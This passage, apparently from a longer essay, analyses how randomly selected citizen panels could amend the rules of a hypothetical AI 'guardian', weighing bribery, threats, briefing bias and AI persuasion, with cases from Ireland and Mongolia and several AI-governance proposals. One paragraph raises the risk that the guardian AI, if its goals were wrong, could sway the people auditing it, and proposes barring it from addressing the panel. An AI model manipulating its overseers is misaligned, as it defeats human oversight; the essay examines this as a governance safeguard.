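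One reason a lottery suits the theorem is that a larger random panel is a bigger sample of the same pool, so its members' average ability stays about the same. Enlarging a committee of the best experts usually means adding weaker ones, which can make its decisions worse.

The weak assumption is that members' errors are independent. A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but members who have all read the same misleading briefing will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the briefing is sound four times in five, and each member is then right 55 percent of the time. When it misleads, each member is right only 45 percent of the time.

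| Panel size | Majority is right after a sound briefing | Majority is right after a misleading briefing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 62% | 38% | 57% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 71% |
| 501 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 79% |

No panel, however large, can be right more than 80 percent of the time, because that is how often the briefing is sound. The three experts would now beat the 501 amateurs, unless the experts also relied on a common source that misled them. After a misleading briefing, the panel of 501 would typically vote about 276 to 225 for the wrong answer, and outsiders would see a comfortable majority with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

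In this example the briefing misleads by accident. An attacker who controls the briefers can choose when to mislead the panel, and would wait for the amendment they care about. Adding members makes bribery harder but does not correct a bad briefing.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could help someone design a pathogen has one, even if nobody knows it yet. Whether people should accept more surveillance to prevent this is partly a question of values, and the encyclopedia notes that philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. A random panel can still show what a cross-section of people think about surveillance after hearing the arguments, but the case for letting it decide then rests more on fairness than on accuracy.

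### Bagg's case for a narrower job

The political scientist Samuel Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that ordinary people drawn by lot are unusually hard to corrupt but should not make laws. He says a lottery blocks three of the ways powerful interests influence career officials.

Selection by lot protects against influence over who gets the job. A company can lobby the minister who appoints a regulator, or pay for an election campaign, but neither method works on a random draw. Bagg borrows a point from the political theorist Peter Stone, that any procedure that lets in good reasons for choosing someone also lets in bad ones. A lottery excludes both, so it makes sense where keeping out the bad reasons is worth losing the good ones.

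Career ambitions can also influence officials. A regulator who hopes for a well-paid job in the industry has a reason to please it, even if nobody ever makes an offer. Officials also gain by doing favours for influential people or following a party line. A panel member who serves for a week and then goes back to teaching has no such career to protect.

Bagg's remaining channel is the outlook that political elites share. They tend to come from privileged groups, defer to the same experts and hold firmly to their party's views. Often this does no harm, but when the experts are wrong or overconfident, they may all miss the same thing. Outsiders are less likely to have the same blind spots. Their political opinions also matter less to their sense of who they are, so new information can change their minds more easily.

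Bagg accepts that attackers could still offer panel members cash or threaten them with violence. He considers these crude methods much easier to police than career incentives, and short service leaves little time for them. He adds that democracies can normally protect jurors through anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial.

This is convincing for the cases he has in mind, such as a firm that wants a favourable ruling from a regulator in a country with working police, but less so for a guardian. Turin's courts could not find enough lay judges in 1977, and Northern Ireland gave up juries in terrorist cases. Police may also be unable to reach a foreign state that threatens a panel member's family. An attacker can promise a panel member a job after the vote, but this requires an actual offer, which the member can report, whereas a regulator may favour a firm in the unspoken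 hope of a job.

Bagg objects to lawmaking by lot because members could be influenced after they are drawn. Legislation has no fixed subject, and each law competes with others for money and attention. He thinks even gifted people would need years of training to form independent opinions on everything a legislature considers. Members who stayed for years would build careers and alliances and become as easy to influence as elected politicians. Members who served briefly would depend on the facilitators who set the agenda, choose the experts and run the discussions. The facilitators would become some of the most powerful people in politics, and interest groups would make extraordinary efforts to win them over.

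Giving each panel a single issue doesn't solve this, because someone must first decide what counts as an issue and how much money or time it deserves. Bagg thinks those may be the most important decisions, and facilitators would make them out of public view.

His remedy is the citizen oversight jury. It would meet for a few days or weeks, with compulsory attendance so that volunteers don't distort it. It would decide whether a particular official decision, such as approving a merger or a defence contract, favoured a private interest over a public interest already defined in law. Openly partisan advocates would argue each side, as in a trial, and the challengers would have to meet a set burden of proof. If the jury found against the decision, it could overturn it or send it for further review.

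This format reduces dependence on staff who seem neutral, because the opposing sides supply most of the information and each has a reason to expose the other's omissions. Bagg worries most that every extra body with a veto makes reform harder. The same concern applies to the supermajorities and second panels a guardian might use.

### Is amending a guardian's rules lawmaking or oversight?

By Bagg's standard, most amendments would be lawmaking. He says that even accepting or rejecting finished proposals is complex and open-ended, because judging a law's overall wisdom requires understanding the policies around it. Bouricius's Policy Jury, which votes yes or no on one bill after a week at most, would therefore not satisfy him. Neither would the nomothetai, who, as Hansen describes them, heard advocates for the old law and the new one and had to decide which was better without any fixed test.

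A guardian's rules could be easier to judge than a state's laws if they covered only one subject. If a guardian only limits AI training, the panel doesn't have to weigh taxes against hospitals. The guardian's charter could also set a test in advance, for example that the training limit may rise only if the proposers prove that models below the new limit can't give serious help with making biological weapons. Advocates can argue before a jury about whether the proposers have proved this, much as lawyers argue about guilt.

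Other amendments could not be judged this way, because no standard in the existing charter could settle whether the guardian should also police biotechnology or should have fewer powers. A jury could still check such an amendment for corruption by asking whether anyone bribed or threatened the people who drafted it, whether the proposers published it on time, and whether the text does what they claim. A separate body would have to decide whether the change was wise.

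Moving the hard judgment into the charter gives more power to whoever writes the test. A test that covers only biological weapons would allow an amendment that made cyberattacks easier. Someone must also phrase the question for each jury, and the phrasing can decide the result when the evidence is thin. "Does the evidence show that the new limit is dangerous?" and "Does the evidence show that the new limit is safe?" put the burden of proof on opposite sides. The two sides' advocates also remain targets for bribery and coercion, like the five advocates whom Athens elected to defend its old laws.

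### Ireland's assemblies and the referendums that followed

Irish voters have approved constitutional changes recommended by panels drawn wholly or partly by lot. The Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 combined 66 randomly selected citizens with 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which 62 percent of voters approved in a 2015 referendum. The Citizens' Assembly that followed had no politicians among its 99 members. It recommended legalising abortion in a wide range of circumstances, and in 2018 about 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

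These results show that ordinary people can work through a divisive question in a few weekends, even though a recruiter improperly filled seven places on the 2016–18 assembly. They don't show that the recommendations were correct, since the assembly and the voters might have agreed only because both reflected the same change in public opinion. Voters have not always agreed with these bodies. In 2015 they heavily rejected a proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents, which the Convention had supported. In 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly, although the government had changed the wording.

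The Irish panels were also only one step in the process. Parliament wrote the amendments and the whole electorate voted on them, so bribing an assembly could not have changed the constitution by itself. A guardian that enforces its rules worldwide would need a referendum of billions of people to have the same protection. Bagg sees the successful Irish assemblies as a kind of oversight and thinks they weakened the parties' control of the political agenda.

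### Mongolia's compulsory poll

Mongolia has gone further by writing a randomly selected panel into its amendment procedure. Since 2017 the law has required a deliberative poll before parliament considers changes to certain parts of the constitution, including those on parliament, the president and the prime minister. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, bring some of them together to read briefings, talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Parliament must discuss any amendment the poll supports, but does not have to pass it.

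*Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* (Fishkin and Zandanshatar, 2017) describes the first poll. James Fishkin directs the Stanford centre that advised on it, and Gombojav Zandanshatar is a member of parliament who promoted the law. Of the 785 people invited, 669 came. Over one weekend, support for a second chamber of parliament fell from 61 to 30 percent, as more people came to believe that the same parties would control both chambers. Support for limiting presidents to a single six-year term fell from 61.5 to 41 percent, and having politicians elect the president remained unpopular. One of the two main parties had promoted the second chamber and the other had promoted the indirect election of presidents, so the random panel was willing to reject what powerful people wanted. Both proposals disappeared from the draft amendments.

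The legal scholar Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu (2017), in *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, objected that the parties had influenced the panel by other means. The ruling party's majority had appointed every member of the council that ran the poll and chosen the six themes. The briefing booklet spent five pages on a proposed State Control Organization, which it called "the best model", and one or two pages on each of the other issues. Parliament's drafting group then treated agreement with broad questions as support for specific institutions. Panel members agreed, for instance, that the principles for appointing judges needed clarifying, and the group used this to propose that parliament, not the president, appoint Supreme Court judges.

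Fishkin and Zandanshatar replied that two of the questions he quoted were not in the questionnaire and that he had left out the balancing introduction to a third. Each of the 18 proposals had a page setting out the arguments for and against it side by side. They also cited the participants' ratings, in which 82.5 percent found the expert sessions valuable and only 17.2 percent thought their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

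The ratings are weak evidence on the point in dispute because participants can notice a pushy moderator but can't easily notice that a theme is missing from the agenda or that nobody has told them about a better alternative. The reply also doesn't address the ruling party's choice of council members.

A compulsory panel protects little if other people can change the procedure, as the next episode shows. In 2019 parliament had allowed only the prime minister and four other ministers to keep their seats in parliament. The Constitutional Court struck down this limit in August 2022. According to Odonkhuu's *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?*, parliament changed the law on amendment procedure on 24 August so that it could confirm the ruling, and removed the limit from the constitution the next day, which left no time to consult a random panel. It also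 barred the court from reviewing constitutional amendments. The prime minister then enlarged his cabinet from 16 to 20 ministers, 14 of whom kept their seats in parliament.

The deliberative council drafted 57 questions for a second constitutional poll, held in February 2023. A parliamentary committee recommended cutting the number, changing some wording and adding a question about rewriting the whole constitution, and the final list had 22. The 795 citizens sampled opposed frequent amendments and a complete rewrite, and wanted parliament to pass the laws needed to carry out the 2019 changes. Odonkhuu says the authorities nevertheless presented the answers as support for a new amendment. Participants had favoured increasing parliament's capacity to represent citizens, which could have meant electing more women or reducing the influence of money, but the authorities took it to mean adding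 seats.

The Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs at Stanford, gives a different account in *Deliberative Polling Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*. It reports that 82 percent of participants with an opinion supported a larger parliament, and 71 percent supported electing some members by proportional representation, which gives parties seats according to their share of the vote. Even if the authorities stretched the answers, the result did not help the ruling party entrench itself. Parliament grew from 76 to 126 seats, 48 of them proportional. In the 2024 election, the ruling party won 68 of the 126 seats, according to preliminary results reported by The Diplomat (2024), compared with 62 of 76 before. An amendment needs three quarters of all members, so the party lost the power to change the constitution alone.

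Mongolia's experience suggests that a guardian's charter would need to protect the rules for appointing the panel's organisers, phrasing its questions and interpreting its answers as strongly as it protects the lottery. Interpretation is the easiest of these to fix, because officials have nothing to interpret if the panel votes on the exact text of an amendment.

### What members learn, and from whom

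Deliberative polls teach people facts. After the first British one, a weekend on crime in 1994, the political scientists Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Roger Jowell found that participants answered more factual questions correctly than before. But such a test measures only what people learned about the topics the organisers chose to cover, so a biased briefing that left out important facts could produce an equally large gain.

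AI companies have also asked the public about their models' rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The same year Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. These exercises show that people without technical training can express clear preferences about an AI's conduct. But the companies picked the topics and were free to ignore the answers, so nobody had much reason to bribe or coerce the participants.

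Term limits for US state legislators offer some evidence about what happens when lawmakers have less time to learn. In 2002 John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed legislators in all 50 states. They found that term limits had given governors and the bureaucracy more influence over legislation and weakened party leaders and committee chairs. The evidence on legislative staff and lobbyists is more mixed. Inexperienced members need the information lobbyists supply, but lobbyists have to build new relationships whenever members leave, as attackers do when panels rotate.

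Term-limited legislators typically have six to twelve years to learn the job, while a panel that sits for a week has far less time. If legislators in states with term limits lose influence to permanent officials, a panel judging changes to a guardian's rules would probably lose more. Owen and Smith's plan to draw facilitators by lot would help prevent a permanent staff from forming, but someone would still have to train the new facilitators each time.

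### Arguments that move the whole pool

An attacker who can persuade the public may not need to corrupt the briefers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people on how well AI systems persuade. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without knowing which, and then rated it again.

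The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and had been paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Of the people who had opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the groups of humans.

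A lottery gives no protection against someone who persuades most of the pool, because a random panel will hold the pool's new opinion. It protects against bribery because the people a briber has paid will probably not be drawn. Suppose 40 percent of a pool supports an amendment at first. A panel of 501 would almost never pass it. If an AI campaign reached everyone, won over 48 percent of the opponents and lost no supporters, support would rise to 69 percent and the panel would almost certainly pass it. A conversion rate of 24 percent, the low end for human persuaders, would raise support to 54 percent and the chance of passage to about 98 percent. Campaigners have always been able to attempt this, but an AI can talk to millions of people at once. Persuasion is also usually legal, so the attacker avoids the risks of offering bribes to thousands of people.

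Those figures overstate what a real campaign could achieve, because the participants were paid volunteers who agreed to talk to a stranger. Most of a real pool would ignore the messages or hear from the other side as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A jury that votes straight after the arguments would therefore decide when their effect is strongest. This favours a second panel that sits months after the first, unless the campaign continues in the meantime.

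Having advocates argue both sides is the obvious protection, but the experiments didn't test it, since each participant heard from only one side. If both sides used AI, a panel might hear the best case for each. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the AI could then favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Those companies could include firms whose training runs the guardian limits.

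In the same study, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage disappeared. A hearing could therefore give each side the same limited time, as the Athenian water clock did, and let members see written evidence only after the other side had answered it. This would prevent one side from winning by volume, but not by lying, because claims seemed to persuade whether or not they were accurate. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

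Members who listen from home to keep their identities secret could consult any chatbot, so the limits would apply only to the official hearing. Keeping members together in a guarded building would prevent this, but it would make them easier to identify and threaten.

The guardian itself would be the most awkward persuader. It would hold the monitoring data the panel needs, and members would want to ask it whether a change was safe. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI with the wrong goals could sway its auditors. A charter could require the guardian to give its data to the advocates on both sides and forbid it to address the panel. Members would then hear its evidence from people with a reason to challenge it, although the advocates would still need a way to check that the data were complete.

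## To whom do members chosen by lot answer?

Members chosen by lot can go to prison for taking a bribe, but they answer to almost nobody for how they vote. If a misleading hearing leads them to pass a harmful amendment, their service will probably have ended before anyone notices the harm. Critics of sortition think this makes such bodies dangerous, while defenders think members who need nobody's favour are harder to influence. Athens held people responsible for the laws they proposed, but not for how they voted as ordinary citizens, and an amendment body could do something similar.

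Accountability requires officials to explain their decisions and to face consequences if people find the explanation inadequate. A panel can publish its reasons as easily as a court can, but a lottery with short terms removes most of the consequences. Members who can't serve again have no reappointment to lose, and after a week they have left office and can't be removed.

### Influence without consequences

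In *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, the political scientists Landa and Pevnick argue that a lottery requires citizens to defer to the people it selects. Citizens can criticise or protest against a random panel, but they have no formal way to punish it. Landa and Pevnick think this is dangerous when combined with pivotality, the chance that one person's choice decides the outcome. An elected legislator also has great influence, but wants to keep the job and so has a reason to use that influence in ways constituents will accept.

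Some critics of selection by lot expect interest groups to reward members with jobs after they leave office. An elected politician who sells favours too openly may lose the next election, but a member chosen by lot has one chance to profit and no future election to lose. Suppose a legislator's seat is worth $200,000 a year and she expects to keep it for ten more years. A bribe that would end her career must exceed $2 million to be worth taking. A price that high would deter a building firm, but probably not a state that wants an exemption from a worldwide ban.

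Unlike the public, panel members also share an interest in voting themselves higher pay or longer terms. If they extended their own terms, they would remove the protection that rotation provides. A charter could prevent this by applying changes to pay or terms only to later panels, much as the US Constitution delays changes to the pay of Congress until after an election.

Landa and Pevnick doubt that punishing bad decisions would help, because cautious people would decline to serve and their replacements might be bolder or keener on fame. Quotas for age and education can't correct this. Compulsory service would, but they think it would restrict freedom too much. That objection seems weaker for a week on a panel than for years in a legislature, since many countries already make jury service compulsory.

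They see no clear reason to expect lotteries to be harder to corrupt than elections, though they do not claim that lotteries are always easier to corrupt. They also welcome randomly selected advisory panels, provided the public treats the advice as useful information and not as a final answer. The more authority a panel has, the more reason someone has to corrupt it, and a panel that can rewrite a guardian's rules would have a great deal of authority.

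A large panel reduces each member's influence, but it also gives each of them less reason to study the question carefully.

In *Against Lottocracy*, the philosopher Umbers (2018) argues that government by lottery creates objectionable social and political inequalities that democracy does not. According to a summary on the pro-sortition blog Equality by Lot (*Umbers*, 2019), he also argues that elections push officials to learn what citizens want and to perform at least minimally well. The blogger calls the useful functions Umbers sees in elections largely symbolic.

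### Deferring to people nobody chose

The political philosopher Lafont (2020) argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that citizens who aren't selected defer blindly if they accept whatever a random panel decides. Lafont calls political deference blind when people have no reason to expect a decision to match the one they would have made with the same information, as when someone picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Some panel members will share the citizens' values, but the citizens can't tell in advance whether most will.

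She accepts, in reply to the philosopher Robert Goodin, that deference isn't blind if someone has good reason to think that majority rule will give them their way most often. A large random panel might nearly meet this condition. If 60 percent of the public would support an amendment after hearing the arguments, a panel of 501 will almost certainly pass it, and a person picked at random has a 60 percent chance of agreeing with the result on reflection. But people who already know that their values put them in the minority have little reason to expect that they will agree.

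An equal chance of serving doesn't help them much either. If a panel of 501 were drawn every year from eight billion people, someone eligible for fifty years would have about one chance in 320,000 of sitting on it. If the guardian enforced its rules worldwide, dissenters also couldn't escape them by moving.

Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, responds to the political theorist Hubertus Buchstein, who would let random panels make binding decisions where politicians have a conflict of interest, such as drawing electoral districts. Buchstein argues that members who don't answer to today's voters may be better able to consider future generations. Lafont objects that if the decision needn't match what citizens want, a few experts could make it faster and more cheaply. If it must match, a panel offers no assurance that it will, because its members often change their minds during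 the hearings while everyone else remains uninformed.

The dilemma leaves out bribery. A small commission of known experts may be cheaper to run than a panel of 501 strangers, but it is easier to corrupt. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone argue in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, a report on a 2012 workshop in Dublin, that the best reason to use a lottery is to prevent corruption and domination. They would have random panels protect the political process, for example by setting ethics rules for legislators, rather than make policy. They add that a lottery prevents bribes and threats only if members start work immediately and outsiders have little or no access to them.

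### How much do elections add?

The critics' comparison is fair only if voters can hold elected officials to account. Guerrero (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, argues that they mostly can't. He distinguishes the power to remove an official from what he calls meaningful accountability, which also requires voters to monitor the official and judge the results. Voters may not know what their representative did, or understand the issue. Even if they do, they may not be able to tell whether the decision was good for the country or for themselves. Guerrero expects officials to serve powerful interests when nobody can monitor them.

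Landa and Pevnick answer that voters can judge results without understanding policies. A voter who knows nothing about interest rates still notices losing a job, and can vote against the government. In *Lot and Democratic Representation*, Zakaras (2010) proposes a legislative chamber chosen by lot, but he too accepts that the power to remove elites makes them somewhat accountable.

Judging officials by results works best when voters see the results before the next election and mistakes can be corrected. An amendment that loosens a limit on AI training might do no visible harm for years and then contribute to a disaster that no election could undo. So elections would probably discipline a guardian's amendment body less than they discipline an ordinary government.

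This weakens the critics' case, but it doesn't show that a lottery is better. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's book, points out that his safeguards against rewarding members with jobs after office might work just as well for elected officials. The remaining advantage of a lottery is that nobody can gain influence over a panel by paying for its members' campaigns.

### How Athens treated officials, voters and proposers

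Athens relied on lotteries more than any modern state does, but it watched its officials closely. They had to pass a screening, the *dokimasia*, before taking office. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the archons, who were senior officials, were asked about their parents and grandparents, their family tombs, how they treated their parents, and whether they had paid their taxes and served in the army. Anyone could then make an accusation before the vote on whether to accept them, but nobody tested whether they would be good at the job.

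When their term ended, officials went through an audit, the *euthynai*. Auditors, also chosen by lot, examined the accounts and brought each official before a jury. The penalty for embezzling or taking bribes was ten times the amount. For a short period afterwards, any citizen could file a complaint about other misconduct. Aeschines says that an official could not leave the country or give away his property until the audit was over.

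Jurors and ordinary voters in the Assembly went through no such audit. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, an old juror boasts that no other office has this freedom. A juror could still be prosecuted for taking a bribe, but not for how he voted.

Responsibility for a bad law fell on the citizen who had proposed it. For a year after the nomothetai passed the law, anyone could prosecute him, and the jury could punish him as well as cancel the law. After that, a court could only cancel the law. Demosthenes' case against the law of Leptines came to trial after the year had run out, so the jury could not punish Leptines.

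In Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, a speaker named Diodotus complains that this division is unfair, because advisers must answer for their advice while the people who follow it answer for nothing. If both suffered equally, he says, the voters would judge more carefully. A contributor to Equality by Lot's *How Athenians Managed the Political Unaccountability of Citizens* (2014) defends the division and doubts that a modern system of sortition could work without a similar way of holding politicians to account.

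The Athenian division suits a body that must be hard to threaten. Proposers choose to come forward, know their text well and are few enough for the police to guard. An attacker who frightens them can stop a proposal from being made but can't get one passed. Panel members are chosen by lot, and there may be hundreds of them. If a court could punish them for their votes, anyone who controlled the court could coerce the panel legally.

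Liability for proposers has its own weaknesses. An attacker could pay someone with little to lose to put their name on a harmful amendment, so a charter might require several sponsors or the backing of an established institution. The threat of prosecution could also deter people from proposing honest repairs. Athens discouraged reckless prosecutions by fining any prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes, but the politician Aristophon still reportedly boasted of being acquitted 75 times of making unlawful proposals. Punishing proposers for hiding payments or known dangers would be safer than punishing them for being wrong.

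### Should the public see how each member voted?

John Stuart Mill favoured public voting, partly because people do not always act as they say they do. If votes are secret, a member could praise an amendment's safeguards in the hearing and then vote to abolish them without anyone knowing. Publishing how each member voted would expose the contradiction.

Making members' votes visible would also let a briber check whether a member had earned the money, and let a coercer see whom to punish. The nearly free bribes in Dal Bó's model also depend on visible votes.

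The public gains little from seeing how each member voted on a panel that serves only once. Voters can use a legislator's record to decide whether to re-elect her, and a judge who sides with one industry in 45 cases out of 50 shows a pattern worth investigating. A panel member casts a single vote and leaves, so she never faces re-election and has no record to examine for a pattern. The individual votes should therefore stay secret, and the public should have other ways to check the panel's work.

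### Checks that leave the vote secret

The panel could publish its reasons without naming members. Critics could then find factual mistakes and propose corrections, though they could not reverse the decision. But if members speak in public, outsiders can reward them for what they say instead of how they vote. Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024) notes that a secret ballot would do less to discourage bribery if lobbyists could watch the debates.

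An attacker could identify a member even from anonymous written reasons, by ordering the member to include an unusual phrase and then looking for it in the published statements. Letting members tick reasons on a standard list does not solve this if officials publish each ballot. With 20 reasons there are more than a million possible combinations, so the attacker could assign a different one to every member. Officials should publish only how many members chose each reason.

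A second check is to audit members' finances after they leave. Suppose the fine for taking a $10,000 bribe is ten times that amount, as in Athens. For someone who weighs only the money, the bribe isn't worth taking if the chance of being caught exceeds 10 percent. Audits are more likely to expose an attack on a large panel, because the attacker has to bribe more people. If auditors have a 10 percent chance of catching each bribe, their chance of catching at least one is 41 percent when five members have taken money and practically 100 percent when 251 have.

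That would come too late if the guardian were already enforcing the bought amendment. A charter could delay each amendment until the auditors had finished, and cancel the vote if they found a bribe. But a briber could pay several years later or give a job to a member's cousin. An attacker who wanted to block a change could also bribe one member in a way the auditors would detect, so that they would cancel an otherwise honest vote. A discovered bribe should therefore lead to a new panel and a new vote, unless the amendment passed by so many votes that the known bribes could not have changed the result.

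Audits also do nothing about threats, which leave no money to trace. Auditors would become targets too, because they would know the members' names. Intrusive audits could also discourage honest people from serving.

A third possibility is for a different body to review the decision. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) answers Lafont by proposing to pair a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public can examine a measure before it becomes law. Elected reviewers can lose their seats, so they face some of the consequences that panel members escape. As with a second panel, an attacker who corrupted only the reviewers could block an amendment but not pass one.

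If elected politicians draft the amendments and a random panel can only accept or reject them, named people are responsible for the text, and panel members decide by secret vote. But Landa and Pevnick warn that whoever sets the agenda can offer a panel something only slightly better than the existing rule. Suppose the present training limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and most members think 2 × 10²⁴ is ideal. If they judge a proposal by how far it is from their ideal, they would accept a limit just under 3 × 10²⁴, although they would prefer a lower one. Drafters would have less room to do this if the panel could choose among several drafts from rival sponsors.

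## What has been proposed for AI, and how would the designs fare against the same attack?

Since 2023, several political theorists and campaigners have proposed that people chosen by lot should help set the rules for powerful AI. Most of the proposals would give these people only an advisory role, and the more ambitious ones include little about how to stop anyone from bribing or threatening them. Nobody wrote these proposals for an AI guardian, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

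If an attacker has already bought 30 percent of the pool, a panel of 501 that votes on the day of the draw is very hard to capture. The attacker would probably capture a permanent board of nine, or a panel of 501 that sits for six months. If two panels must each approve a change by a two-thirds majority, they would almost never pass one the attacker had paid for, but the attacker could usually stop them from correcting a mistake.

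### A council that chooses constitutions for AI models

The proposal closest to an amendment body is in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026). AI companies already write constitutions that set out the values and rules their models should follow. Frazier wants 100 randomly selected Americans to choose three such constitutions, and a company would have to train its models on one of them to qualify for federal contracts. He expects few companies to refuse, and he thinks other large customers would also come to prefer approved models.

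Members of this People's AI Constitution Council would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. They would choose constitutions but not draft them. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would analyse the candidates and test models trained on them. If AI advanced so far that a constitution became inadequate, CAISI could convene the Council and suggest amendments. Each new Council could keep, amend or replace what the last one chose.

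Frazier wants the 100 to be representative so that they don't favour narrow interests, but he doesn't explain how the draw would achieve this or mention bribery or threats. He offers the plan as a brief sketch and accepts that its details may contain fatal flaws.

The long term looks like one weakness. If the names became public when the briefing started, members would be exposed for 27 months. An attacker who could approach ten a week would reach all 100 before the briefing ended. The attacker might not need to approach members, because AI experts from government and industry would compile the training materials. A company could then help teach the Council about constitutions while its own was among the candidates. CAISI's staff would also stay while Councils came and went, much like the officials who filled the bags in Florence.

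### Assemblies for the whole world

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has argued for lotteries in AI governance for several years. In a 2023 essay for Fortune, she, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang cited the precedent of the Conference on the Future of Europe, which included four panels of 200 randomly selected Europeans.

Later that year OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas argued that the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy. According to Democracy Without Borders, they suggested replacing or supplementing the appointed board with a citizens' assembly selected from around the world. The episode also shows that people can defeat a small board without bribing any of its members.

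Landemore's most detailed plan appeared in August 2026. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

1. AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do. The answers would produce a draft constitution within months.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems acting as facilitators.
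3. Citizens' assemblies in every country, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Unlike a treaty, the result would not be binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments that flout it damage their reputations. States or companies that refused to take part could also lose access to joint safety research and chip-sharing arrangements.

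Landemore doesn't discuss bribery or threats, but she worries about the AI systems that would turn public input into a text. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average person. A few companies would also control the models. Anyone who could influence the summary in the first stage could shape the draft without approaching any citizens, and people in the later stages would have to notice and undo the change.

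*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, September 2026) calls for an assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. The essay compares the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player gives up if they doubt that the others will cooperate. The players therefore need someone whom all sides believe to verify that everyone is slowing down. An assembly could do this only if the United States and China were each confident that the other had not bribed its members, so protection against bribery would matter even if the assembly never passed a binding rule.

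### Who would have binding power?

The non-profit One Project goes further than Landemore. Its *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a Global AI Assembly, in which citizens' assemblies chosen by lot would set binding goals and red lines for AI. A permanent body of experts, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would turn these into technical standards. Existing governments would do most of the enforcement, through measures such as controls on advanced chips. One Project cites a poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules.

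It argues that assemblies chosen by lot would be harder to capture because they "have no donors to please". That would probably reduce the influence of campaign money, but a member with no donors can still take a bribe. The permanent experts would also be a tempting target. If an assembly forbade "unacceptable risk" and left the experts to define it, an attacker could ignore the assembly and spend years trying to bribe or coerce the experts.

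The founding document of an earlier proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA), describes a general assembly chosen by lot that would act as a legislature for AI companies, alongside an executive committee and an arbitration system.

Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* replies to *The Intelligence Curse*, in which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful people will lose their reasons to invest in everyone else once AI can do human work. Vergne proposes several juries working in parallel on safety, the economy, rights and global resources. Another jury would resolve conflicts between them, and an open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert briefing. He doesn't specify the juries' size, terms or legal powers.

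Vergne says that random selection "shields against capture", but two of his design choices would weaken that protection. If the ledger showed how each member voted, a briber could check it before paying. He also values being able to reconvene a panel quickly, but if the same people reconvened, attackers would know their names and have plenty of time to reach them. The jury that resolves conflicts would be the most valuable one to bribe, because it could overrule the others.

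Other organisations have mostly offered general principles or advice. DemocracyNext says that lotteries, deliberation and participation should underpin AI governance, and wants assemblies to look for common ground that a supermajority supports. It has no active project on AI governance. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists ways to organise a worldwide public dialogue on AI, whose results would inform policy and industry. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that a global assembly was being set up, though it would deal with climate first.

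| Proposal | Who is drawn | Length of service | Power | Answer to bribery and threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier | 100 Americans | two years, after a three-month briefing | chooses and amends constitutions, binding on companies that want federal contracts | none |
| Landemore | a global assembly, after national ones | not stated | moral and reputational | none |
| One Project | assemblies from local to global level | not stated | binding goals and red lines | no campaign donors |
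| Vergne | parallel juries and one above them | not stated | oversight, legal force not stated | random selection |

AI companies have their own reasons to like research on sortition and deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on these methods, and notes that AI labs have funded some of it. The funding doesn't make the research wrong, but if companies also paid for the assemblies that regulate them, they could influence who organised the draw and wrote the briefings.

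### One attack on four designs

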